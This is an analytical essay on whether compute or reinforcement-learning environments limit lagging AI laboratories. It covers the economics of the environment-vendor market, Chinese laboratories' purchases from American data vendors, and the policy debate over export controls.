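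*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2026, provides the strongest evidence against the compute view. It compares what a model gains from more environments, more tasks, and more rollouts on each task. The first two comparisons held the total number of rollouts and training steps fixed, so adding environments did not also add training. At all three model sizes, performance rose most steeply with the number of environments and least steeply with the number of rollouts per task. Extra rollouts mostly refine what the model can already learn from a task, whereas a new environment exposes it to different tools and different responses to its actions.

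In two projects that generate environments automatically, models improved when trained on many environments. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 environments made the model much worse, probably through overfitting, while 100 brought substantial gains and 526 brought more. In *Agent-World* (2026), going from no environments to nearly 2,000 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, although the gains became smaller after 500.

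These results suggest that having only a few dozen environments seriously limits a laboratory, whether it is leading or following. They matter less for a leader that already has thousands, if returns diminish at the frontier as they did in *Agent-World*. The studies also suggest that extra compute on a fixed set of tasks stays useful for longer than talk of a bottleneck implies, but that at some point money is better spent on a more varied set. All of them used models that are small by frontier standards, and none shows where that point lies for a frontier laboratory.

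### How little each rollout teaches

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord used information theory to analyze the efficiency of RL. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For most of pre-training, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model may write thousands of tokens and then receive at most 1 bit.

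A rollout of 10,000 tokens yields at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that the long software tasks laboratories increasingly want to train on take a million tokens, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, he estimated that reinforcement learning yields between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training.

If he is right, RL on long tasks needs an enormous amount of compute. At Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens, a single bit from a million-token rollout costs at least $15. A laboratory with ten times the compute can run ten times as many of these rollouts.

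The same arithmetic also shows the value of good tasks. A rollout yields a full bit only if the model had an even chance of success. For a success rate p, the information is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Each rollout yields about 0.14 bits of information at a success rate of 2%, and about 0.01 bits at 0.1%. A follower whose tasks have a 50% success rate gets up to seven times as much information from each rollout as a leader whose tasks have a 2% success rate. That would offset most of a tenfold compute lead, but a leader with well-chosen tasks would keep its whole advantage.

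Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. A verifier that gives partial credit can provide more than 1 bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. It helps a model to learn whether a program works, but usually not to learn the exact wording of a careless comment on a discussion board.

Ord suggested that RL has nevertheless worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pre-training gives a model its breadth. DeepMind's early Atari programs became superhuman at individual games, but learning one game usually interfered with learning another. If RL on language models is similarly narrow, a laboratory will need environments for every kind of work it wants its model to do. Ord's argument would then support both the view that compute sets the gap and the view that environments do, since each skill would need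 a lot of compute and its own supply of tasks.

### What followers say they lack

Laboratories that are behind know from experience which shortage hurts them more. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, reported their views in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Nvidia's hardware remains the standard for training, he wrote, and "everyone is limited in progress by not having more of it". The laboratories would buy more if it were available. They spoke well of chips from Huawei and other makers for inference, which means running a finished model.

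Lambert's hosts were also short of good environments. They found the data that Chinese vendors sell relatively poor and often built environments themselves, but by Lambert's account it was chips they were desperate for. This is one visitor's summary of private conversations, and a chip shortage is a more comfortable explanation for being behind than a lack of skill. Another possible explanation for the hosts' emphasis on chips is that their engineers can build missing environments but not missing processors, which would make chips the harder constraint for these laboratories even if environments were just as valuable.

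The difference in resources is large, but its size depends on the measure. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group put China's AI build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level, which makes the American build-out five to nearly seven times as large. Rhodium expected 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as the year before. The rating agency Moody's found a similar gap, with spending of about $140 billion by leading Chinese companies and more than $785 billion by six American ones, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

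Other estimates fall on either side. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much as Chinese ones in data centres in 2025. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports that a team affiliated with the think tank China Finance 40 Forum put all AI-related spending, including model training, at $840 billion for the United States and $220 billion for China, a ratio of just under four. Counting only capital expenditure by big technology companies, the team found a ratio of eight.

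These are national totals, and much of the spending goes on serving customers. The ratio between two laboratories can be much larger, as Ho's comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu shows. Capital expenditure also excludes processors that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice the US government moved to restrict in November 2026. But export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, so each dollar they spend may buy less computing power.

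Money may be as much of an obstacle as access to chips. Stan quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models", and Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks finance will probably be more decisive in the long run. A laboratory short of money will also have trouble buying environments, but the founder's complaint was about the cost of training large models.

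### What the budgets show

American laboratories also spend far more on compute than on environments. Greenblatt thought a company could reasonably spend 5% of its budget on environments. For OpenAI, whose total spending in 2025 he estimated at around $30 billion, that would have been $1.5 billion. Even $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. Given those prices, he evidently meant something closer to what the industry calls tasks. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments, about 6% of its annual compute bill, which is close to Greenblatt's proportion.

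Companies that could spend their next billion on either processors or reinforcement-learning environments have put most of their money into processors. This is what one would expect if computing power still sets the gap, because these companies know better than outsiders what limits their models.

But an input can be important even if it takes a small share of the budget. An examination board spends far less on the answer key than on examiners, and the examiners can't mark without it. A laboratory's spending on tasks depends on their price and how many good ones it can find, as well as how much it needs them. If it could buy as many good tasks as it wanted at today's prices, it would keep buying until another dollar spent on tasks was worth no more than another dollar spent on compute. Low spending would then mean that more tasks would add little. But if good tasks run out first, spending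 stays low however much the laboratory would gain from more of them.

Prices are more informative than totals, because laboratories should bid up the price of anything scarce that they badly need. In early 2026 the usual price per task was still below Mechanize's forecast, which is modest evidence that computing power still sets the gap. However, if vendors respond to demand by selling worse tasks at the same price, the price per task can hide a rise in the cost of good ones.

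## The case that scarce environments favour the leaders

In pre-training, a follower with a tenth of the leader's money had a tenth of the processors but similar data. In RL, as Kourabi and Patel point out, laboratories no longer all have access to the same data, so the same follower may also have only a tenth of the tasks. The leaders also have popular products, business partners and experienced staff, which help them get good tasks or use them better.

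### Outbidding the followers

A leader can pay to keep a task from its rivals. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Most of the specialised start-ups that Kourabi and Patel describe keep their environments closed, sell them under exclusive contracts, and concentrate on one to three customers. Anthropic has been the first customer of dozens of such companies, offering them exclusive contracts and sometimes advice on building environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just to get private code repositories from which to make tasks.

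Exclusivity is an expensive way to stay ahead, though. Suppose a task costs $1,000 off the shelf and $4,000 to $5,000 with exclusive rights. A follower with $10 million can buy 10,000 off-the-shelf tasks. A leader with $100 million can buy 100,000 of them, or 20,000 to 25,000 exclusive ones. A leader that buys only exclusive tasks therefore gets just 2 to 2.5 times as many as the follower, despite spending ten times as much. Paying for exclusivity makes sense if the exclusive tasks suit the leader's model much better, or if the leader gains a lot from denying them to others.

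The contract doesn't stop another vendor from building something similar. If one company sells Anthropic a copy of a workplace messaging program, a competitor can make its own copy and sell it to a follower. Vendors' limited capacity may be the more serious problem for followers. A large order from a leader may leave a small vendor with no time for anyone else, even without an exclusivity clause.

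Anthropic's buying may eventually help its competitors. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants many vendors so that environments become a commodity and some types get cheaper. An active market also attracts investors, who subsidise the vendors' costs. They believe Anthropic requires most vendors to use particular software frameworks for running their environments, so that it can manage them all. If the strategy works, Anthropic gets new environments first, but its competitors later have more vendors to choose from and pay lower prices.

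The wider market for expert-made training material has grown quickly. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026) reported that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, put it at $3 billion by the end of October.

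These figures include more than spending on environments, since Mercor also sells rubrics, evaluations and experts' judgments of model answers. Even so, the $614 million from all of Mercor's customers equals only about 7% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the same six months. A leader could therefore buy far more training material without giving up many processors, if vendors could supply it.

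Not all of that 91% comes from the leaders, because Mercor's customers also include newer laboratories such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, as The Information reports. Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody (November 2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that developers of open models, makers of AI applications and large companies were drawing on the same experts, evaluation methods and post-training infrastructure that Mercor had built up for the frontier laboratories. So some of the know-how that the leaders paid to develop is now available to others, even if the tasks themselves are not.

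Mercor expects its revenue from AI start-ups and large companies to overtake its revenue from foundation-model companies by 2028, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. This is a projection for investors, and many of the new customers won't be trying to catch up with leaders such as OpenAI. A bank, for example, might train an open model to handle its own paperwork.

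### Building in private

Laboratories also build environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that they had recently been doing "substantially more" of this. Doing so saves them the vendor's margin. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子, with most of the rest going to the contractors. At a 33% margin, a laboratory that hired the same people directly could get up to 50% more work for the same money, before recruitment and management costs. Those costs are easier to justify if a laboratory needs experts all year round than if it needs only a few hundred tasks.

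OpenAI is building an in-house team for this work, and Kourabi and Patel expect that as the team grows, OpenAI will get more data for the same cost. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it launched. A laboratory may also know more than any vendor about some kinds of work, especially AI research. It can turn problems its researchers have faced into tasks, which an outside company would struggle to do even if it had the money.

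Secrecy is another reason. A vendor that receives an order for several hundred tasks in tax accounting learns what a future model is supposed to do, and so does anyone who gets hold of the vendor's records. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024 and worked for all the main laboratories. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several of those laboratories largely stopped using it. Kourabi and Patel say the laboratories did not want Meta to see which data they needed most. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach there in March 2026, and according to 茄子 the suspension was still in force in July. A leader has more to lose from such leaks than a follower, whose plans are less useful to competitors.

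If laboratories keep their best environments to themselves, followers can't buy them. But in-house work has not yet replaced the market. Mercor's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months of 2026 (Outlook Business, *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, 2026), even though its largest customers had good reason to do more of the work themselves. Much of this work is routine. For example, laboratories have outsourced the copying of websites because it takes a lot of ordinary programming. They probably keep a smaller set of environments private, mostly in areas where they have special knowledge or don't want competitors to know their plans.

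### Learning from users

A company with a popular product can see what people want done and where its model fails. In Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, a podcast interview from April 2026, the researcher Zhang Chi argued that this was the main reason American coding agents were pulling further ahead of Chinese ones. Zhang had spent a year at Seed, the ByteDance division that develops its language models. He said American companies can ask users around the world to rate answers and then train on the ratings. People didn't trust the weaker Chinese models with important work, so their developers got little useful feedback and had trouble improving them.

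Nathan Lambert's visit to China gives this some support. He reports in Interconnects that the researchers he met all mentioned building software with Claude, which is nominally banned there, while only some mentioned using their own laboratories' tools. Their use of Claude gave Anthropic a chance to learn from the work that would be most useful to Chinese laboratories.

Still, Zhang worked on mathematical proofs that a computer program could check, so he had little to do with user feedback. Later in the interview he said the general reason for the widening gap was slow iteration, which he tied to the shortage of chips. ByteDance owns Doubao, China's most-used chatbot, so it has plenty of users. If Zhang's argument is right, the number of users matters less than whether they bring the model difficult professional work.

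To turn a record of use into a task, someone has to reconstruct the situation in which the user made the request and find a way to score the result. The record does help in choosing which tasks to build. One researcher at a smaller laboratory told Barber and Denain that people who build tasks need to know how others use the tools.

Google has perhaps the greatest potential advantage of this kind. It owns Docs, Sheets, Slides, Drive and Maps, so it can train a model in the real programs without building copies, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. But Google had yet to use this advantage fully in January 2026, when Kourabi and Patel wrote that it was mostly a matter of "time and politics" before the company used its product managers' knowledge to train Gemini, its main family of models.

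A company doesn't need a leader's compute to benefit from its users, as Cursor shows. Kourabi and Patel attribute the success of Cursor's models to user data. Its customers are programmers at work, so they bring the kind of problems a coding model needs to learn from. Cursor also offers other companies' models, and Zhang told Into Asia that ByteDance's international divisions could use Claude through it. A follower can therefore attract users with a leader's model and learn from what they do before its own model is good enough to attract them, though it then depends on a competitor for that model.

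Cursor learns mostly about programming. To get similar information about accounting or medicine, it would need a product that accountants or doctors use. Leaders with general-purpose assistants have users in all these fields, so they are more likely to learn which task to build next when they move beyond code.

### Software owners as partners and gatekeepers

A program's maker usually knows its interface and edge cases better than anyone trying to copy it. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on online shopping. The terms of these partnerships are not public, but Barber and Denain think it likely that the software companies often help create environments or tasks. Leaders are more attractive partners than followers with few users because they can offer a product access to more customers.

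Website owners can also keep AI agents out. Amazon blocked most of them from its site, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping agent. Kourabi and Patel explain that shoppers who send an agent don't see advertisements. Amazon also has its own models and shopping assistant to promote. In January 2026 OpenAI was negotiating for access, and the outcome may have depended on whether OpenAI agreed to use Amazon's cloud services and chips. Few followers could offer Amazon that much business.

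Outsiders need data from products such as Gmail to build realistic copies of them, and Google has made that data harder to collect. Kourabi and Patel expected Google, Meta, Microsoft and X to restrict access to their services as far as they could, although competition law might limit this.

Such restrictions favour whoever owns the software, who isn't always a leader in AI. Amazon blocked OpenAI, though Amazon's own models were not at the frontier. Some Chinese followers own important software too. Alibaba runs large shopping sites, and the delivery company Meituan keeps specially trained versions of its language model for its own products, according to Interconnects. A laboratory without such a business, whether it leads or follows, has to negotiate access to the software or make copies of it.

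Copies are often good enough for training. Riley reports that the start-up Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on before Mercor bought it in July 2026. If a website owner blocks an agent from the live site, a laboratory can still train it on an imitation. But the owner can make the imitation harder to build and the skill less useful, since an agent that has learned to shop on a copy of Amazon still can't place an order on the real site.

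### Getting more from the same purchase

Two laboratories can buy the same environment and benefit from it to different degrees. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories tend to be more interested in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than in RL, because large RL systems are hard to get working. In SFT, a laboratory trains the model to imitate examples of tasks done well. It can get these examples by running an environment and keeping the successful rollouts, which it adds to its other training data. It doesn't need the software that large RL systems use to keep thousands of environments running while repeatedly updating the model.

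SFT needs only one good rollout per task, while RL needs several with different scores. Another interviewee considered SFT more practical when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable verifier is hard to build. However, in SFT the model only sees how to succeed. In RL it also learns from its own failures and can discover methods that nobody has shown it. A laboratory with a working RL system can use both methods. Kourabi and Patel say that rollouts from website copies go back into later stages of training, so a leader can use an environment for RL first and then reuse the results as examples.

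The evidence that followers can't do this is thin, because it comes from one anonymous founder and vendors often don't know what customers do with their products. Another founder said it would be hard to tell how much customers used environments for RL rather than for producing examples. According to Kourabi and Patel, Qwen's developers at Alibaba were spending only about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training, which fits the idea that followers were slow to adopt large-scale RL. But they also estimated that Google, which was not a trailing laboratory, had probably spent less than 5% on post-training when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. They credit Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, with infrastructure that can run more than 10,000 copies of environments at once, so at least one follower has solved a large part of the engineering problem.

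A laboratory that trains models faster can also improve its environments faster. Zhang repeated a rumour to Into Asia that Google could complete a full cycle of pre-training and post-training in three months, while ByteDance needed about six. He attributed the difference to Google having more researchers and chips, and said its internal software was also much better. If the rumour is true, Google gets four chances a year to find out which environments helped and replace the ones that didn't, while ByteDance gets about two. Much of that advantage comes from compute, so counting it again as a benefit of better environments would be a mistake.

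### China's own data industry

Chinese laboratories can't easily make up for these disadvantages by buying from domestic data vendors, given that Lambert's hosts thought little of them. According to Interconnects, the laboratories' researchers instead spent a significant part of their time building RL environments, and larger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba had their own data-labelling teams.

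Building environments takes researchers away from other work. An American laboratory can pay a vendor to do it instead, although it still has to check what it receives. Chinese companies build their own partly because the vendors' environments are poor, but Lambert also found that they generally prefer to own important technology. Meituan and the electronics company Xiaomi train their own general-purpose models, whereas he thought similar American companies would buy a service. Some laboratories might therefore keep building environments themselves even if better ones came on the market.

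Zhang's account is less favourable. He told Into Asia that many people in Chinese companies preferred quick methods to investing in a proper supply of data. Many relied on distillation instead of paying experts to write detailed solutions. Zhang thought Chinese companies had become very good at distillation but had spent too much time on it. He had once expected lower wages to give China an advantage in producing data, but American companies can hire people all over the world, and their data seemed better to him.

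The two accounts could both be true, since Lambert visited several laboratories and Zhang knew one from the inside and others through friends. A company can also build environments for some skills and rely on distillation for the rest. Neither measured the quality of the data, so the claim that Chinese vendors are worse rests on the impressions of buyers, who had reason to look closely.

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that Chinese venture capital firms were trying to set up domestic environment suppliers that would charge less than Western ones. They expected a successful supplier to speed up Chinese laboratories' move to large-scale RL considerably, if the laboratories had enough compute. About four months later, Lambert's hosts were still dissatisfied, and no Chinese vendor of Mercor's standing appears to have emerged publicly since. Laboratories that can't build or buy the environments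 they want in China have to look abroad. Kourabi and Patel believe Moonshot and Z.ai have bought from the American vendor Surge.

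## The case that purchasable environments favour the followers

Moonshot and Z.ai can buy from an American vendor because a finished environment is just a set of files. The vendor pays engineers and experts once to build it, and ChinaTalk describes the overhead of selling it to more customers as "functionally zero".

Suppose a vendor spends $300,000 building a copy of an office program with a set of tasks, and a leader pays $400,000 for it. The vendor makes $100,000. If four followers then pay $100,000 each for the same files, and the vendor spends $10,000 setting up each follower, it makes another $360,000. Each follower pays a third of what the environment cost to build.

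Actual margins show the same incentive to resell. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that the data vendor Micro1 has a gross margin of 80–90% on ready-made data that it can sell to several customers, well above Mercor's 33% across all its sales. Resale also helps explain why exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, since a vendor that expects four or five buyers should charge roughly that multiple to sell to only one.

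Environments lose value as models improve, so vendors want to sell them quickly and to as many customers as possible. The leader outgrows a task first. A follower some months behind may still fail it often enough to learn from it, and by then the vendor has good reason to cut the price. But the follower can't wait too long. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory could eventually use a model such as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to make example slides or even a slide-making environment, and would no longer need the vendor.

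A follower also avoids paying for failed designs. Before it buys an environment, an American laboratory may already have found the bugs in the first version and the rubric that rewarded the wrong behaviour. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories reportedly buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products are good. An exclusive contract protects the files, but the vendor's staff still remember what went wrong and can avoid it when they build something similar for the next customer. Surge, for example, advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

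Stealing the files is even cheaper than buying them. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese account of the data industry, says that a security breach at Mercor leaked four terabytes of data. Shortly afterwards, ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* called the advantage from specialised data a "rapidly vanishing" American asset.

### Sales to Chinese laboratories

Two investigations in 2026 found that Chinese followers were using this market. In August, Anna Tong of Forbes reported that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary in Forbes's Bosnian edition, lists Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing among the sellers, and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers. Some contracts were for off-the-shelf datasets.

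*The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk based on the Forbes report, reports that the vendors' sales teams went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet their usual American customers. They found Chinese laboratories there with lists of what they wanted to buy. Tencent wanted training data for finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

In November, ChinaTalk named nine companies that it linked to work for Chinese laboratories: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. ChinaTalk had seen data showing that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba, and someone at a Chinese laboratory said their employer bought from Mercor.

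Some vendors depend on this business much more than others. AfterQuery reportedly gets about half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue from Chinese customers, whereas Mercor got only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from them. But Mercor planned to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (Osawa, The Information, November 2026). Two people with knowledge of the plan said the company hoped to win more customers in the region, including Chinese model developers.

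The $500 million total is a rough figure that two data-labelling entrepreneurs heard from executives at Tencent and ByteDance and passed on to Forbes, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. It covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. EconoTimes notes that ChinaTalk's evidence varies between the nine companies and does not establish that all of them sold environments.

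The figures for individual vendors account for only a small part of the $500 million estimate. Chinese customers provide 2% of Mercor's $2 billion annualised revenue, or $40 million, and about $50 million of AfterQuery's. That leaves around $410 million for Surge, Turing and everyone else. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought Surge's entire revenue was close to $1 billion a year. So either Chinese customers provide a large share of some other vendors' revenue, or the estimate is too high.

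Even if the estimate is right, it averages $83 million for each of the six laboratories, far below the $1 billion or more that Anthropic reportedly discussed. Cheap off-the-shelf products make up for only some of that difference.

### Whether the purchases improved Chinese models

Kourabi and Patel believe that access to Surge's environments "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They reason that when a company advertises better slide decks or spreadsheets, the improvement comes directly from more RL.

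This supports the claim that RL mattered, but it doesn't show whose environments were responsible. Chinese laboratories also build their own, and they can train on a stronger model's outputs. RL also doesn't account for most of the improvement in every recent model. According to ChinaTalk, Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, made its main gains through RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from supervised fine-tuning. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the purchased environments, but Kourabi and Patel don't offer that comparison.

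Their claim is still plausible. Mercor's own experiment with an open Qwen model suggests that purchased tasks can improve performance, and a laboratory is unlikely to keep buying environments that don't help. But the public evidence can't show whether purchased environments accounted for a huge part of the improvement or only some of it.

The same problem arises with Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in July 2026. Ali Ansari, Micro1's founder, says K3 shows the results of American vendors' work for foreign competitors. He also says his own company doesn't sell to Chinese developers, so he is criticising his rivals. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reports that others suspect Moonshot relied on distillation. Both explanations could be partly right, but only Moonshot can know how much each contributed.

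Recent events at Z.ai, as Zhipu AI is known abroad, suggest that purchased environments can't make up for a shortage of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that the company delayed its releases because new American limits on renting advanced processors abroad had reduced its access to them. If the report is right, whatever Z.ai bought from Surge did not prevent the delays.

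### How much compute a proven environment saves

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories save compute by buying environments that American laboratories have already tested. It cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70% of the time spent on RL post-training, but that figure doesn't show how many rollouts a laboratory avoids by buying a tested environment.

A laboratory uses rollouts both to test whether an environment is any good and to train the final model. Buying a proven environment reduces the rollouts needed for testing, but the model still has to attempt each task many times in the final training run.

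A laboratory that needs 100 working environments has to test 200 candidates if half of them turn out to be useless. The table below compares this laboratory with one that buys 100 proven environments and doesn't test them. One unit of compute is the amount the final run uses on one environment, so the final run uses 100 units in every case.

| Compute for one test | Test candidates, then train | Buy proven environments, then train | Saving |
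|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 units | 110 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.2 units | 140 | 100 | 29% |
| 0.5 units | 200 | 100 | 50% |

A cautious buyer that tests all 100 purchases saves half as much. These numbers are illustrative, because laboratories don't publish what they spend on testing environments. If most of their compute goes on experiments, as Ho found, the saving could be substantial, though many of those experiments concern algorithms and pre-training rather than environments.

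Buying environments could also make the final run more efficient if fewer of the tasks are broken or impossible. But the vendor will usually have set the difficulty to suit a leader's model, so a follower may need more rollouts per task. Older tasks avoid this problem, but they teach skills that the leader already has.

ChinaTalk adds that the savings are especially valuable in China, because rollouts are a form of inference and need a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips are short of. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* also identifies memory as the main limit on domestic chip supply, and forecasts that it will hold 2026 output to about 250,000–300,000 chips of the class of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Even a modest reduction in test rollouts would therefore ease one of the Chinese laboratories' worst shortages.

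The time saved may matter more than the compute saved. According to Forbes BiH, ready-made datasets let Chinese laboratories skip months of development and testing. If so, these datasets reduce the capability lag even when the final training run costs just as much.

### Free environments

Followers can also get some environments for free. Prime Intellect, a start-up that publishes its own environments, runs the Environments Hub, which Kourabi and Patel say is meant to become a single source for RL environments. OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face launched in October 2025, provides a common interface for environments and a place to share them.

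A common interface makes it easier for a laboratory to use environments built by others, because it doesn't have to adapt its training software to each one. Kourabi and Patel describe how HUD, a company that makes tools for building environments, puts a program such as a browser or a game in a container and adds a server. The server translates the model's commands, such as a click at a point on the screen, into actions in the program and returns the result. The laboratory can then run many copies at once.

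Coding has the largest free supply of environments, because programmers have already published the problems and the tests. SWE-rebench, a public collection of Python tasks, began with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 GitHub repositories. An automated pipeline filtered and tested them, leaving 21,336 tasks, which is less than 5% of the original number but not far short of the number DeepSeek used for V3.2.

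There is no similar public archive of legal or financial work, because law firms don't publish their clients' files with tests for checking the work. Free collections are therefore least useful for the professional tasks that vendors charge most for. In coding, they should help a follower with few environments of its own more than a leader, whose models have probably learned most of what they can from these tasks.

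### Whether China's workforce can supply the tasks

China has a great many engineers and other professionals who could build tasks. If tasks are the scarce input, this should be an advantage that chip controls can't remove. Language doesn't have to be an obstacle either, since Kourabi and Patel note that experts can write data in any language and another model can translate it.

Alibaba and ByteDance already recruit these experts through their own platforms, Siriser and Xpert. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that the companies pay teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) for tasks that can take hours. A contributor might show how to assess a company's profitability or draft legal advice. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger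 part in data annotation, including for RL.

Investors are interested too. In September 2026, UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was raising about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to 硅星人Pro. Alibaba was rumoured to be leading the round, with Tencent and the venture firm HongShan, formerly Sequoia China, taking part. UniPat may be the closest Chinese equivalent to Mercor, though its valuation would be only an eighth of Mercor's.

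Cheap labour has not made the data especially cheap, however. 硅星人Pro prices some records of what a user did in a program at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $450). Full records of workplace tasks can cost around 10,000 yuan ($1,500). These prices are similar to what American vendors charge for a task, and a laboratory that buys a record still has to turn it into a task and add a verifier.

Quality is a bigger problem. Chinese laboratories have started to calculate the return on the data they buy and to compare models trained with and without a particular dataset. 硅星人Pro reports that some have blacklisted vendors over messy data, and cites claims that experts have lent their names to model-generated data. Even *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, credits American companies with expert-level work and Chinese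 ones with cheap, large-scale "basic annotation".

This fits Barber and Denain's finding that managing experts is harder than recruiting them. A large workforce doesn't immediately give a country people who know how to design and check RL tasks. But Chinese buyers are becoming more selective, which should push the worst vendors to improve or close. The workforce argument is therefore more convincing for future Chinese models than for those already released.

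### What American export rules cover

Since 2022, American restrictions on AI exports to China have mainly covered chips and the equipment used to make them. Wing VC says that on 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licensing requirement to any buyer with a Chinese parent company. The change was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries.

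In June 2026 the government also briefly restricted access to a model, when BIS sent Anthropic a private letter about Claude Fable 5, then its newest model. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the letter restricted access from other countries and by foreign nationals in the United States. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic took the model offline, then restored access on 1 July after the government lifted the restriction. McGuire also said that the Trump administration was not enforcing the Biden administration's controls on model exports.

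No similar restriction applies to RL environments or other training data as such. An environment containing secret weapons designs would presumably need a licence for the designs, but an ordinary set of accounting tasks does not. Dagher argues that policymakers could use existing law to stop the sales but "completely ignore" data providers.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese companies it considers linked to the military does not stop the sales either. Tencent and Alibaba are both on it, though Tencent disputes its designation. The list restricts the Defense Department's purchasing, and companies that do business with the government must comply with it, but an American vendor can still legally sell to Tencent. The Atlantic Council notes that export controls on AI services also do not cover the foreign subsidiaries of listed companies. A new rule on environments could have the same gap unless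 it explicitly included them.

### Whether to restrict the sales

Supporters of a restriction think it makes little sense to control chips while American companies sell the other main input. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, quotes Representative Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who wants vendors to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts. Surge has worked for the US Army and the Air Force. In a report covered by Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), the free-market advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy calls for targeted restrictions and closer scrutiny of federal contractors that sell to Chinese buyers.

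Training on some tasks could also be dangerous. ChinaTalk warns that coding environments can make a model better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that biology environments could help with the design of weapons. However, EconoTimes reports that ChinaTalk's investigation did not establish that the sales included cybersecurity or biology environments. It adds that training on ordinary coding work does not necessarily give a model cyber capabilities. This concern is a stronger argument for controls on certain kinds of environment than for a ban on the whole trade.

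Voluntary restraint by vendors is unlikely to achieve much. Scale AI gave up a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, but its competitors kept selling to Chinese customers, according to Roko's Basilisk. A vendor that refuses Chinese customers gives up its most profitable kind of sale, while the laboratory it turns away can often find another supplier.

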